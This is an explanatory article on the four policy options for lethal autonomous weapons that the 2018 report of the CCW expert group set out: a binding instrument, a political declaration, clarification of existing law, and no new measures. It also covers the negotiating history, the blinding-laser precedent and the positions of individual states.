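# The four policy options for lethal autonomous weapons in the 2018 CCW expert report

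## What the 2018 report says and where it came from

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are usually described as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which conducts these talks, adopted a report that sorted the proposals into four categories: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, clearer implementation of existing law, and no further legal measures. The list fills about half a page of the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Its wording is odder than the phrase "four options" suggests, and it commits states to less.

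### The treaty and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 and opened it for signature the next year. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen call it an umbrella treaty in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* because its rules on weapons are in protocols attached to it. The three original protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States later added one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war. At the end of 2018 the CCW had 125 parties, known as High Contracting Parties, though not all had accepted every protocol. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to it, as the parties recalled in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

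The CCW's design suits new weapons because states could add a sixth protocol, on LAWS, without reopening the other five. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the parties in 2016 that the convention was "a living instrument", meant to adapt as weapons change.

The parties to the CCW meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. At all these meetings, and in the GGE, they decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no party objects. They have no obvious vote to fall back on. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), for instance, set no majority for decisions and refer back to Article 8 of the convention. So a state that has no intention of joining a protocol can still prevent the others from negotiating it there. The others can negotiate elsewhere, as some did when an amended protocol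 on mines fell short of a ban and states that wanted one wrote a separate treaty outside the CCW. The consensus rule also applies to procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that the parties had to hold their November 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers.

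### From informal meetings to the 2018 sessions

The issue of autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the human rights side of the United Nations. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, took it up after meeting Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator who had reported on it. She pressed member states to move it to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where sixteen countries spoke in favour of using the CCW. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the first, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, participants accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and human rights law applied to all new weapons, but they could not agree whether autonomous weapons would be illegal under IHL. The meetings were not binding, and their chairs submitted the reports under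 their own responsibility, as happened again in 2018.

*From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) reports wide support for a more formal body at the September 2016 preparatory talks for that year's Review Conference. In December the conference set up the GGE, open to all parties, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The first session did not take place because some parties had not paid their dues and UN accounting rules required the money in advance, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Davis and Verbruggen). That left five days of meetings in November 2017.

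The parties set the 2018 mandate in the same month. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), they gave the group another ten days, kept Gill as chair, and required it to adopt its report by consensus. The group had a discussion mandate, which required it to meet and report, rather than a negotiating mandate, which would have required it to draft an agreement.

The group met on 9–13 April and 27–31 August 2018. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 84 countries at the April session. Surber's *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (2018) counted more than 82 in August. Policy options were the last of four substantive topics, after the characteristics of the weapons, the human role in using force, and military applications of the technology.

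The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records the questions Gill used to open the April debate on options. Gill asked whether existing law was flexible and comprehensive enough, whether new law was needed, whether states should seek politically binding codes of conduct, or whether the issue needed to mature before anyone chose a response. Gill also asked whether there was an option in between, and what states could learn from rules made at the national level or by industry. The August categories clearly come from these questions, but waiting for the issue to mature did not become one of the four.

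Delegations returned to the options on Wednesday 29 August, and Gill circulated draft conclusions that evening, according to Acheson (2018) in *New law needed now*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes further drafts dated 30 and 31 August and a version of 1 September. Delegations finished after one o'clock on Saturday morning. Acheson's (2018) *Mind the downward spiral*, an angry account by a campaigner, reports that many of them had not expected to negotiate a text at all. In the last hours, the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused any reference to the weapons' alleged benefits. The adopted conclusions support this account, since they mention neither human rights law nor "benefits". Because the conclusions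 required consensus, they kept only what no delegation cared enough to block.

### What paragraphs 27 to 32 contain

The conclusions form Part III of the report, paragraphs 21 to 32. Paragraph 27 opens the passage on options with the dangers that delegations had raised:

- harm to civilians and combatants in breach of IHL;
- arms races that worsen regional and international security dilemmas, and a lower threshold for using force;
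- proliferation, including acquisition and use by terrorists;
- hacking of the weapons and interference with them;
- loss of confidence in civilian uses of the same technology.

The group recorded "a diversity of views on potential risks and challenges", but it did not find that any of these would happen.

Paragraph 28 holds the four categories. In substance they are as follows.

1. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a CCW protocol. This entry covers two proposals: an instrument with prohibitions and regulations on LAWS, and a mandate to negotiate one that would ensure human control over the weapons' critical functions, which are the selection and the attack of targets.
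2. A political declaration, a public commitment that creates no legal obligation. It would set out principles such as the necessity of human control and the importance of human accountability, with some elements of transparency and technology review.
3. Clarity on how existing law applies. Delegations proposed further discussion of the human-machine interface and of existing obligations. They also saw a need for practical measures, best practices and information sharing, including on Article 36 reviews, the checks that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all uses.
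4. No further legal measures, on the ground that IHL already applies in full.

The 2018 report numbers only three of the four options. The opening sentence of paragraph 28 refers to "four categories, including" and then names three. The bullet points that follow begin "Under the first category", "Under the second category" and "Under the third category", but the last has no such label and records only that "a view was also expressed that no further legal measures were needed". Without the word "four", a reader could fairly take this bullet as a dissent from everything above it. Counting it as the fourth option is still the most natural reading, and Boulanin and colleagues count it that way, but the drafters gave it a visibly lower standing than the other three.

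The fourth option in the report rules out only new legal measures, which is narrower than many readers assume. Boulanin and colleagues describe it as "doing nothing", that is, leaving the situation as it is. But a government that holds this view could still train its operators differently or exchange experience on weapons reviews. It could also sign a political declaration, since a declaration makes no law.

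The group also noted that delegations had discussed the pros and cons of the options, but paragraph 28 leaves out almost all of them. The only argument given for any of the four options is the full applicability of IHL, in the last bullet. Readers therefore can't tell from paragraph 28 why a state might prefer a declaration to a treaty.

Paragraphs 27 to 32 of the report don't identify which states backed which option. The drafters wrote that a proposal "was made" or that something "was felt", without naming any country. That information has to come from working papers, statements and observers' accounts, which need to be read with care. For example, Boulanin and colleagues list Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as supporters of the fourth option. They cite Acheson, whose account differs slightly. It describes the five states blocking anything beyond a discussion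 mandate for 2019 and calling concrete action premature. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, likewise lists the five as opponents of a treaty, a declaration or any other new measure. But a state can think a negotiation premature without believing that existing law will always be enough. Only days earlier, Acheson had placed Australia among the apparent supporters of a political declaration. Australia may have liked the declaration in principle but resisted a mandate to pursue it, though the report can't settle this.

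In paragraph 29 the group added that the options "were not necessarily mutually exclusive". This is clearly true of most pairs. States could issue a declaration first and negotiate a protocol later, and could share their practice on weapons reviews throughout. The first and last options are harder to reconcile, because either new law is needed or it is not. The phrase was also useful when no option had consensus, because every delegation could accept that wording without giving up its own preference.

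In paragraph 30, the group endorsed continuing in the CCW, which it called an "ideal platform" for discussions aimed at common understandings. It did not mention negotiations there. It noted in paragraph 31 that delegations disagreed about its future mandate, and recommended in paragraph 32 that the GGE meet for ten days in 2019 and adopt its report by consensus. The recommendation repeats the November 2017 mandate almost word for word, with the year changed and the sentence about the chair left out. The group did not select or rank any of the four options there, or propose narrowing them down.

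### The chair's summary in Annex III

Much of what people quote from the 2018 report comes from Annex III. The group adopted the report by consensus, but paragraph 20 describes this annex as a summary of the discussions "prepared under the Chairperson's responsibility". It is Gill's account of what delegations said, expanded from the summary he had written after the April session. A point's inclusion in Annex III therefore shows only that Gill judged somebody had made it, whereas Part III contains text that no participating state was willing to block.

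The annex is more informative than paragraph 28, which refers only to "prohibitions and regulations". It mentions a comprehensive ban as one form that binding rules could take. It also records that several delegations called for a moratorium on developing LAWS, and that others proposed a standing group of technical experts to give early warning of new developments. Neither idea appears among the four categories. The annex also notes that several delegations wanted to assess the technology's possible benefits further, a subject the Latin American delegations had kept out of the conclusions.

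The annex reproduces the negotiating mandate that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed, which aims to ensure "meaningful human control" over critical functions. Paragraph 28 describes the same proposal but omits the word "meaningful". States had failed over two sessions to agree on what the word meant, and Gill's list of candidate terms in the annex ranges from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of".

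Gill wrote that some delegations thought "better application" of existing law was sufficient, which would require more of governments than leaving things alone. Some delegations wanted to understand the subject better before considering any option, a position that had dropped out between April and August but now reappeared. Waiting was in effect a fifth position, and a recommendation for ten more days of talks suited the states that held it.

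### Four options for an undefined weapon

States were comparing policy options without having agreed which weapons the options would cover. According to paragraph 22, some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up progress. Annex III lists nine attributes or descriptions that delegations had suggested. One covers any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Another requires a system to enter a "complex adaptive self-learning mode" once launched. A third is limited to unmanned means "other than ammunition" that carry out combat and support tasks without an operator taking part. Delegations also did not agree on whether the weapons already existed.

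The reach of a ban on LAWS would depend on which description of LAWS it used. For example, one delegation presented the group with an anti-tank artillery system whose human operators choose only the target area. Each of the warhead's two munitions then scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and self-destructs if it doesn't. Nobody can recall the munitions after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Under the broad description, a treaty banning LAWS would arguably require those states to give it up. Under the description that leaves out ammunition, the treaty would probably not cover the system, and under the self-learning description it would forbid only much more advanced machines. A government asked in 2018 whether it supported "a ban on LAWS" could not know which of these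 treaties was meant.

Some delegations wanted to decide on policy first and let that shape the definition. A working definition would have needed consensus, so requiring one before negotiations gave every state another opportunity to block them. The lack of a definition affected the four options differently. A binding instrument needs a defined scope, because states must know what they are giving up, while a declaration can use looser language about human control. Existing IHL applies to every weapon, so it needs no definition of autonomy. The states most content with existing law therefore had the least to lose from leaving the question open.

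## A treaty or a political declaration

Under two of the four options, states would have made new commitments on LAWS, either in a legally binding treaty or in a voluntary political declaration. Supporters of each wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. They disagreed about whether a political declaration was enough, and whether it would make a treaty more likely or take its place.

### How a CCW protocol is made

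A treaty on LAWS could stand alone, but the GGE works inside the CCW, so a sixth protocol was the obvious form. Article 8 of the CCW, in full the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), lets any party propose a protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, then asks all the parties whether they want a conference on it. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite every state, including those outside the CCW. States can also take up a new protocol at a Review Conference, as they did in 1995.

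The CCW therefore allows negotiations to start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this route to governments as a fallback for the November 2026 Review Conference and puts the necessary majority at 65 parties. On the same reading, 63 of the 125 parties would have been enough in 2018. It is less clear how such a conference would approve a text. Article 8 lets a majority call the conference but sets no majority for approval. It requires only that states adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and an opponent could attend and insist that this means consensus.

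Adopting a protocol does not by itself bind any state. Each state decides separately whether to consent, and a state can belong to the CCW without accepting any particular protocol, provided it accepted at least two when it joined. A protocol needs twenty consents to enter into force, and it then binds only the states that have accepted it. In a war where some belligerents have accepted the protocol and others have not, Article 7 keeps it binding among those that have. A belligerent that has not accepted it has no obligations under it unless it agrees to apply it. A party can withdraw on a year's notice, although a party at war must wait until the fighting ends. A LAWS protocol could therefore be in force without binding the United States or Russia.

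### The blinding-laser precedent

Campaigners who wanted a ban before the weapons spread could point to the CCW's Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, as a precedent. States adopted it on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. According to the ICRC press release in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon had been made illegal before it was used in battle.

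Doswald-Beck (1996) gives the fullest account in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She was then deputy head of the legal division at the ICRC, which had lobbied hard for the ban. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed in 1986 that states declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and by January 1995 twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, with only the United States opposed.

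Norinco, a Chinese company, then offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to injure soldiers' eyes. In the United States, manufacturers were about to supply the army with a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the Review Conference opened, the Pentagon reversed its policy. The chairman of the negotiations set aside only four half-days to finish the text.

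The United States strongly influenced the wording. The protocol covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, a phrase from the new Pentagon policy. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, and negotiators left it out, although Austria secured a ban on transfers. States must take feasible precautions against blinding people with ordinary military lasers, such as range-finders, but incidental blinding does not breach the protocol. By July 2023, 109 of the CCW's 126 parties had accepted the protocol, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

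This gives supporters of a LAWS treaty some encouragement, because one government dropped its opposition within months. But its defence department had already decided it could do without the weapon. In August 2018 neither the United States nor Russia was close to such a decision, and Acheson reported that both said they would reject a negotiating mandate.

### What a treaty would require

Annex III of the 2018 report mentions three possible contents for binding rules, and they would work quite differently.

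The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a complete ban on developing and using LAWS. This is the easiest rule to explain to the public, but it also depends the most on how LAWS are defined.

Another possibility was to combine prohibitions and regulations, as the CCW already does for mines. Its amended mines protocol bans the use of anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and allows the use of mines without a self-destruct mechanism only inside fenced areas. A LAWS protocol on this model could forbid some systems and restrict where, when or against which targets armed forces use the rest. The later two-tier approach has the same structure.

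The third proposal, which Boulanin and colleagues credit the ICRC with articulating, was a positive duty to keep human control over the critical functions. This duty focuses on the people using the machine rather than the machine, so negotiators would have less need to describe a forbidden weapon. They would instead have to agree on how much control is enough, which had proved hard in the 2018 sessions.

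In working paper WP.14, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the parties to create an open-ended group at their November 2018 meeting to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would impose a duty of "meaningful human control". The proposed mandate, which the United Nations reproduced in Annex III, is one sentence long. It contains no deadline or definition and does not specify whether the instrument would be a protocol or a separate treaty.

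All three governments were on the campaign's list of states calling for a ban, yet their sentence does not mention one. Whether the sentence amounts to a ban depends on how LAWS are defined. If LAWS are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, a duty of human control over selection and attack rules them out, because no weapon could meet the duty and still be a LAWS. Some delegations preferred a wider description that included systems with only basic automation. Under that description, states could keep LAWS that met the duty, so it would regulate them rather than ban them. The ambiguity was probably useful, since governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted regulation could both support the text.

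### How many states wanted a treaty

Two large groups of states backed binding rules. The Non-Aligned Movement, which Reaching Critical Will describes as the largest bloc at the UN, submitted a paper in March 2018 calling for an instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". The African Group went further in April, when it recommended concluding an instrument "at the earliest" and said that fully autonomous weapons outside human control "should be banned".

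Acheson relied on such statements in writing that the vast majority of countries wanted negotiations in 2019. Counts of individual governments are far lower. In May 2018 the campaign listed 32 states that wanted new law and 26 that wanted a ban, according to Wareham's report. The six states only on the longer list were Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia, although South Africa had delivered the African Group's statement in favour of a ban. The campaign was inviting governments to confirm these group positions in national statements, which suggests that it did not assume every member shared its group's position.

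By late November the usual figure was 28, which Boulanin and colleagues describe once as the number of states supporting a legally binding instrument and once as the number favouring a prohibition. The second description is more likely to be right, because the campaign had counted 32 supporters of new law six months earlier, and 28 fits well as an update to the earlier count of 26. Three of the 28 (Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe) were not parties to the CCW.

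That left 25 of the 125 parties in favour of a ban, while the majority route would have needed 63. Some others would surely have agreed to a conference without favouring a ban, and the group statements suggest there were many of them. But the campaign also listed about a dozen states that opposed negotiating new law, including France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was the only major military power among the ban's supporters.

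### China's ban on use

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the spring session, China became the only permanent member of the Security Council to support a ban. When the campaign asked for details, the Chinese delegation explained that it meant a ban on use, so states could still develop and produce the weapons. Two years earlier, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the 2016 Review Conference, China had called for a protocol on the use of LAWS similar to Protocol IV, which covers blinding lasers. Protocol IV is similar to China's 2018 position in that it doesn't ban production, but it does ban transfers, which China's explanation did not cover.

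The definition in China's April 2018 working paper, WP.7, narrows the proposal much more. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, quotes five characteristics:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
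- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions.

If a weapon must have all five of China's characteristics to be banned, hardly any would qualify. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. The ban would also exclude the anti-tank munition that delegates discussed in 2018, which nobody can recall after release, because it looks for particular targets and does not learn. Indiscriminate effect is a strange criterion, because IHL already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. China was therefore offering to ban weapons that no army could lawfully use and few commanders would want.

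The proposal still had some value. It put a nuclear power on record in favour of a new protocol, and negotiators could have tried to widen the definition. But counting China among the 28 suggests more agreement than there was, because a Chinese-style ban and the campaign's ban would cover almost none of the same weapons.

### The French and German declaration

In November 2017, France and Germany proposed that states begin instead with a political declaration. Their working paper appears as WP.4 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to Annex III, states would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons systems.

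States might later develop a code of conduct and confidence-building measures, which in this field mostly involve telling each other how they develop, test and use such systems. The proposal also allowed for a technology review to alert governments to relevant advances. Under the principles, each government could decide what control meant in practice.

France and Germany argued that a declaration would send a strong political signal, show that states could agree on something, and give the CCW more time for detailed work. They thought both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept a declaration. Boulanin and colleagues say that "a number of Western states" supported the idea but do not name them. Judging by Acheson's account, Australia was one of them, although it resisted a stronger mandate days later.

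Supporters wanted the declaration for different reasons. Some delegations doubted that non-binding measures would be enough and saw it as an interim step towards a treaty, perhaps a CCW protocol. Others saw it as a compromise that would make a treaty unnecessary, at least for the time being. Treaty supporters were suspicious of the sponsors because of their record, and had some reason to be. France explicitly rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018, and the campaign listed Germany among the opponents too. Germany later proposed that the 2019 mandate focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document", wording that allowed for a treaty, a declaration or another report.

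### Verification, stigma and speed

The first objection to a treaty is often that compliance would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval before firing can look identical to one that does not, because the difference is in the software, which a state could change after an inspection. Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that violations would be extremely difficult to detect, partly because autonomy is hidden and partly because nobody has settled where a ban would begin.

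The objection is strongest against a ban on development. Negotiators faced the same problem with blinding lasers in 1995 and dealt with it by leaving production out of the ban. A duty of human control would be somewhat easier to check, because states could require systems to record who approved an attack and when, though the state under suspicion would hold the records. Other governments could not verify compliance with a declaration either, but a state that keeps a vague promise while its rival cheats has given up less than one that has scrapped a weapon.

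Supporters of a ban reply that stigma can achieve much of what inspection would. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, observes that no state, including those outside the protocol, had used blinding lasers in war, and suggests that the ban's stigma may have helped. If so, a LAWS treaty could restrain countries that never joined it, which would partly make up for the limits of Article 7.

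Crootof offers another explanation for the laser ban's success: states gave up little and knew exactly what they were giving up. They could still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily, and other lasers that blind by accident. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than people and operate where people could not survive, and some were already in service. Crootof associates twelve factors with successful bans and finds only one of them, pressure from civil society, clearly present for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch answers that the weapons' revolutionary potential makes a ban more urgent. That may be a reason to want a ban, but it does little to show that armed forces would respect one.

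The laser case can't settle how much stigma matters, because armies would not have used a weapon they did not badly need, with or without stigma. Crootof's argument is also weaker against the other treaty proposals. She thinks states may regulate what they refuse to prohibit. Ideally, she would have them negotiate a new framework convention on autonomous weapons, with protocols on topics such as accountability and proliferation.

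A declaration is faster in principle, since it takes effect when states issue it and needs no parliamentary ratification. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba also appealed to speed, but in favour of a treaty. They argued that formal negotiations had to begin to keep technology from outpacing the CCW, and a declaration designed to buy time for more discussion would not have met that concern. Protocol IV took nine years from the first Swedish and Swiss proposal to adoption, and nearly three more to enter into force. Governments spent most of that time deciding whether the issue mattered to them, and little of it drafting, so a declaration on the same subject might have taken just as long.

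### Declarations outside the CCW

Inside the CCW, a declaration needs the same consensus as a treaty mandate, so a state that objects to both can block both. The declaration is at a slight disadvantage, because Article 8 lets a majority call a conference on a protocol but not on a political declaration. On this view, France and Germany were asking treaty supporters to settle for a weaker outcome that was no more likely to be adopted.

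But a declaration does not need the CCW. Any group of governments can publish one, and nobody outside the group has a veto. Foreign ministers did so in September 2019 through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an initiative that France and Germany had launched. They attached the GGE's *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which by then numbered eleven, and encouraged states to promote them worldwide and develop them further. They also called on states to help the GGE clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework". Although the consensus rule did not bind the ministers, they endorsed principles that the GGE had already adopted by consensus and left the harder questions to the GGE.

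In 2023 the United States organised a declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy, which covers all military AI, including weapons. Governments that endorse it accept that they should review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them and be able to deactivate systems that malfunction, but they are not legally bound to do so. The declaration does not include the central commitment of the French and German proposal, that a human will make every final decision on force. By the end of 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

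The two declarations answer the objection about consensus because they were made outside the CCW. Treaty supporters could also negotiate outside it, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did. In either case, the states that go outside gain control of the text but lose any influence over those that stay. The loss is smaller for a declaration, because even its signatories can ignore it without breaking the law.

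## Clarifying existing law or adding no legal measures

Every delegation in Geneva accepted that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and the third and fourth options both rest on that agreement. Governments that favoured the third option, clarifying the law, thought states still had to work out what it requires of people who use these weapons. Those that favoured the fourth, no further legal measures, thought armed forces only had to obey existing law.

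IHL requires commanders to attack only military targets, to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It does not specify how long before an attack a commander may make these judgements, which matters if a weapon searches for hours before it strikes. The US Department of Defense addresses this in its Directive 3000.09, according to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the August paper listed in the 2018 report as WP.11. Under the directive, an attack can be "unintended" even against an authorised target if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because of a ceasefire. Designers must therefore ensure that the weapon finishes its attack within the time the commander intended,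 or else stops or requests further instructions.

Supporters of clarification would want other states to compare rules like this one and perhaps agree on common ones. Those who favor no new measures could reply that IHL already forbids commanders from launching a weapon without knowing whether it will strike lawful targets.

### What clarification would produce

Much of the work would concern Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The article gives no guidance on how to carry them out, so governments have set up quite different procedures. The United States, which has not ratified the protocol, reviews weapons under Department of Defense rules.

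Argentina devoted its 2018 working paper, WP.2, to these differences and summarised the argument in *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019). States that import weapons usually review them when they buy them, and their procedures tend to lack a developer's technical and scientific expertise. Argentina proposed a compendium of good national practice, starting with purchases, and a comparison of the procedures for weapons that states develop themselves. In the questionnaire, Argentina asked governments, among other things, whether the reviewers' decision is binding, whether a buyer relies on another country's review or runs its own tests, and whether it has ever rejected a weapon. Australia had already described its own procedure in WP.13, which UNODA lists as *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*.

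A state could support better reviews without being satisfied with existing law. Argentina described its proposal as a complement to any other option, and Surber counts Argentina among the states that demanded a treaty. When Argentina listed the options from the 2018 report, it named a declaration, a binding instrument and the application of IHL, but omitted "no further legal measures".

Autonomy makes legal reviews harder. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the August session that reviewers must decide which changes to an existing weapon require a new review, which criteria to apply, what expertise they need, and what to do when testing cannot establish how a weapon will behave. Delegations had asked in April whether a self-learning system would need a review every time it changed itself. If so, a single check at purchase would soon be out of date. Sanders and Copeland (2020)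 therefore recommend in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that legal review begin during design and continue while the weapon is in service. Some countries already do part of this. The United Kingdom, for example, said in 2023 that it tests new weapons for legal compliance at several stages of development.

Clarification could also produce agreement on the stages of a weapon's life at which people must be involved. Gill used a chart called the "sunrise slide", which by August had six stages: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and abort, and assessment after use. For instance, designers can give operators a way to intervene, and commanders can fix when and where a weapon may use force. In the chart, national rules could cover every stage, while international rules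 might reach only some. The British paper, WP.8, dealt with the same "touchpoints". UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that delegates referred to WP.8 as a starting point on human control.

This approach is weak because a state can claim a great deal of human involvement in a weapon that nobody supervises when it attacks. Some delegations answered that spreading control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, because people remain accountable at each one. That accountability may help to assign blame after a bad strike, but it does less to prevent one.

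The United States supported only part of this programme. It wanted states to share their practices and to review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, both before formal development and before fielding. It opposed codifying best practice or setting international standards, because new technology could make them obsolete almost immediately. Other delegations wanted agreed standards for weapons reviews, so states disagreed about how far clarification should go. The US objection is persuasive for technical standards, such as a permitted error rate for a sensor, but weaker for procedural ones. A rule that engineers must take part in reviews, or that states must publish a summary, would still apply when the software changed.

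### The American case for autonomy

The United States also argued that new restrictions could cost civilian lives. Its April paper, WP.4, in full the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), describes five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm:

- munitions can destroy or disarm themselves when they miss or are no longer needed;
- software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians;
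- computer models can give faster and better estimates of the damage a strike would do;
- weapons that find and track targets themselves can hit them more accurately, with fewer or smaller warheads;
- robots and automatic defences can give troops under fire more time to consider their response.

The paper's most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Precision helped, but people chose the target. Other examples, such as software that analyses video or locates the source of gunfire, do not attack anything. Most of the paper's examples are therefore compatible with a treaty that requires human control over the critical functions. The CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions seek out tanks and armoured vehicles, supports the American case better,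 because a broad ban could remove it and an army might replace it with a less discriminating weapon.

The argument also covers the harm done in each attack but not how often armies attack. A more accurate weapon reduces civilian deaths if armies use it for attacks they would have made anyway. But if it makes using force cheaper or less risky, they may attack more often. Delegations had listed a lower threshold for using force among the dangers, but the United States did not address this possibility in WP.4.

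At the August session, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits and complied with IHL, using it would be more ethical than refusing to. Dörmann warned that a machine able to start an attack by itself creates uncertainty about where, when and what it will strike, and so may fail to comply with IHL. Their disagreement was partly factual, since Korpela expected such machines to make more accurate decisions than people in uncertain conditions. The group's conclusions omit the word "benefits", but the guiding principles include a milder form of the American idea, that states should consider how the technology might help in "upholding compliance with IHL".

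### Objections to relying on existing law

Outsiders can rarely judge how good a state's weapons reviews are, because few states publish them. By April 2016, only six states had given even a short outline of their procedures in the talks on LAWS, according to Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit named after the provision. A compendium would help, but only as far as governments chose to contribute.

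Nobody outside the government checks its legal reviews of weapons. In 2018, delegations discussed how to monitor any international standards for these reviews, and some worried that verification could amount to interference in a state's internal affairs. A ministry that wants a weapon can therefore decide that the weapon is lawful based on evidence it collected itself. Independent lawyers within the ministry may still stop a bad project, though outsiders would seldom hear of it.

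Ayman Sorour of Protection, a non-governmental organisation, pointed to violations of IHL and human rights law in Syria and Yemen, including by states that called existing law sufficient. He questioned what it would be worth for those states to apply that law to autonomous weapons. Acheson reports the remark with approval. But states that break existing treaties might break a new one too. A specific prohibition would help mainly by making a breach easier to recognise, because it is simpler to establish that an army used a forbidden weapon than that a commander misjudged proportionality.

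Some of the dangers that delegations listed, such as an arms race or terrorists acquiring the weapons, fall largely outside international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how states fight. A weapon could pass every legal review and still lead to either. Supporters of no new legal measures could address these dangers through export controls and computer security, but could not rely on IHL alone.

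### Which states wanted no new measures

Acheson's account does not fully support Boulanin and colleagues' list of five states that backed the fourth option. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), all five and the United Kingdom spoke in the debate on options on 29 August. The table combines observers' accounts with the governments' own available papers and statements, but the evidence for Israel, Russia and South Korea is second-hand.

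| State | On a treaty or declaration | On existing law | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejected work on either | States should apply it, comply with it, share practice and review weapons | No new measures, with voluntary clarification |
| Russia | Rejected work on either | States should apply it and comply with it | No new measures |
| Israel | Showed little interest in a declaration and preferred more discussion | Unclear | Unclear |
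| South Korea | Opposed immediate new restraints and wanted more clarity first | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia | Called a ban premature but seemed to favour a declaration | Wanted more work on Article 36 reviews and human involvement | Clarification |
| United Kingdom | Refused treaty negotiations but was open to discussing a declaration | Considered it sufficient | No new measures, though open to a declaration |

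Of the five states listed, Australia fits least well. In a statement on 21 November, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), its delegation called a ban "premature at this stage" because states had no agreed definition and no broad understanding of the technology. It asked the GGE to keep working on the characteristics of LAWS, human involvement and Article 36 reviews, and to look more closely at humanitarian benefits. These requests are close to the option of clarifying existing law. The United Kingdom is not listed, although its working paper described existing law as sufficient to govern weapons from design to disposal.

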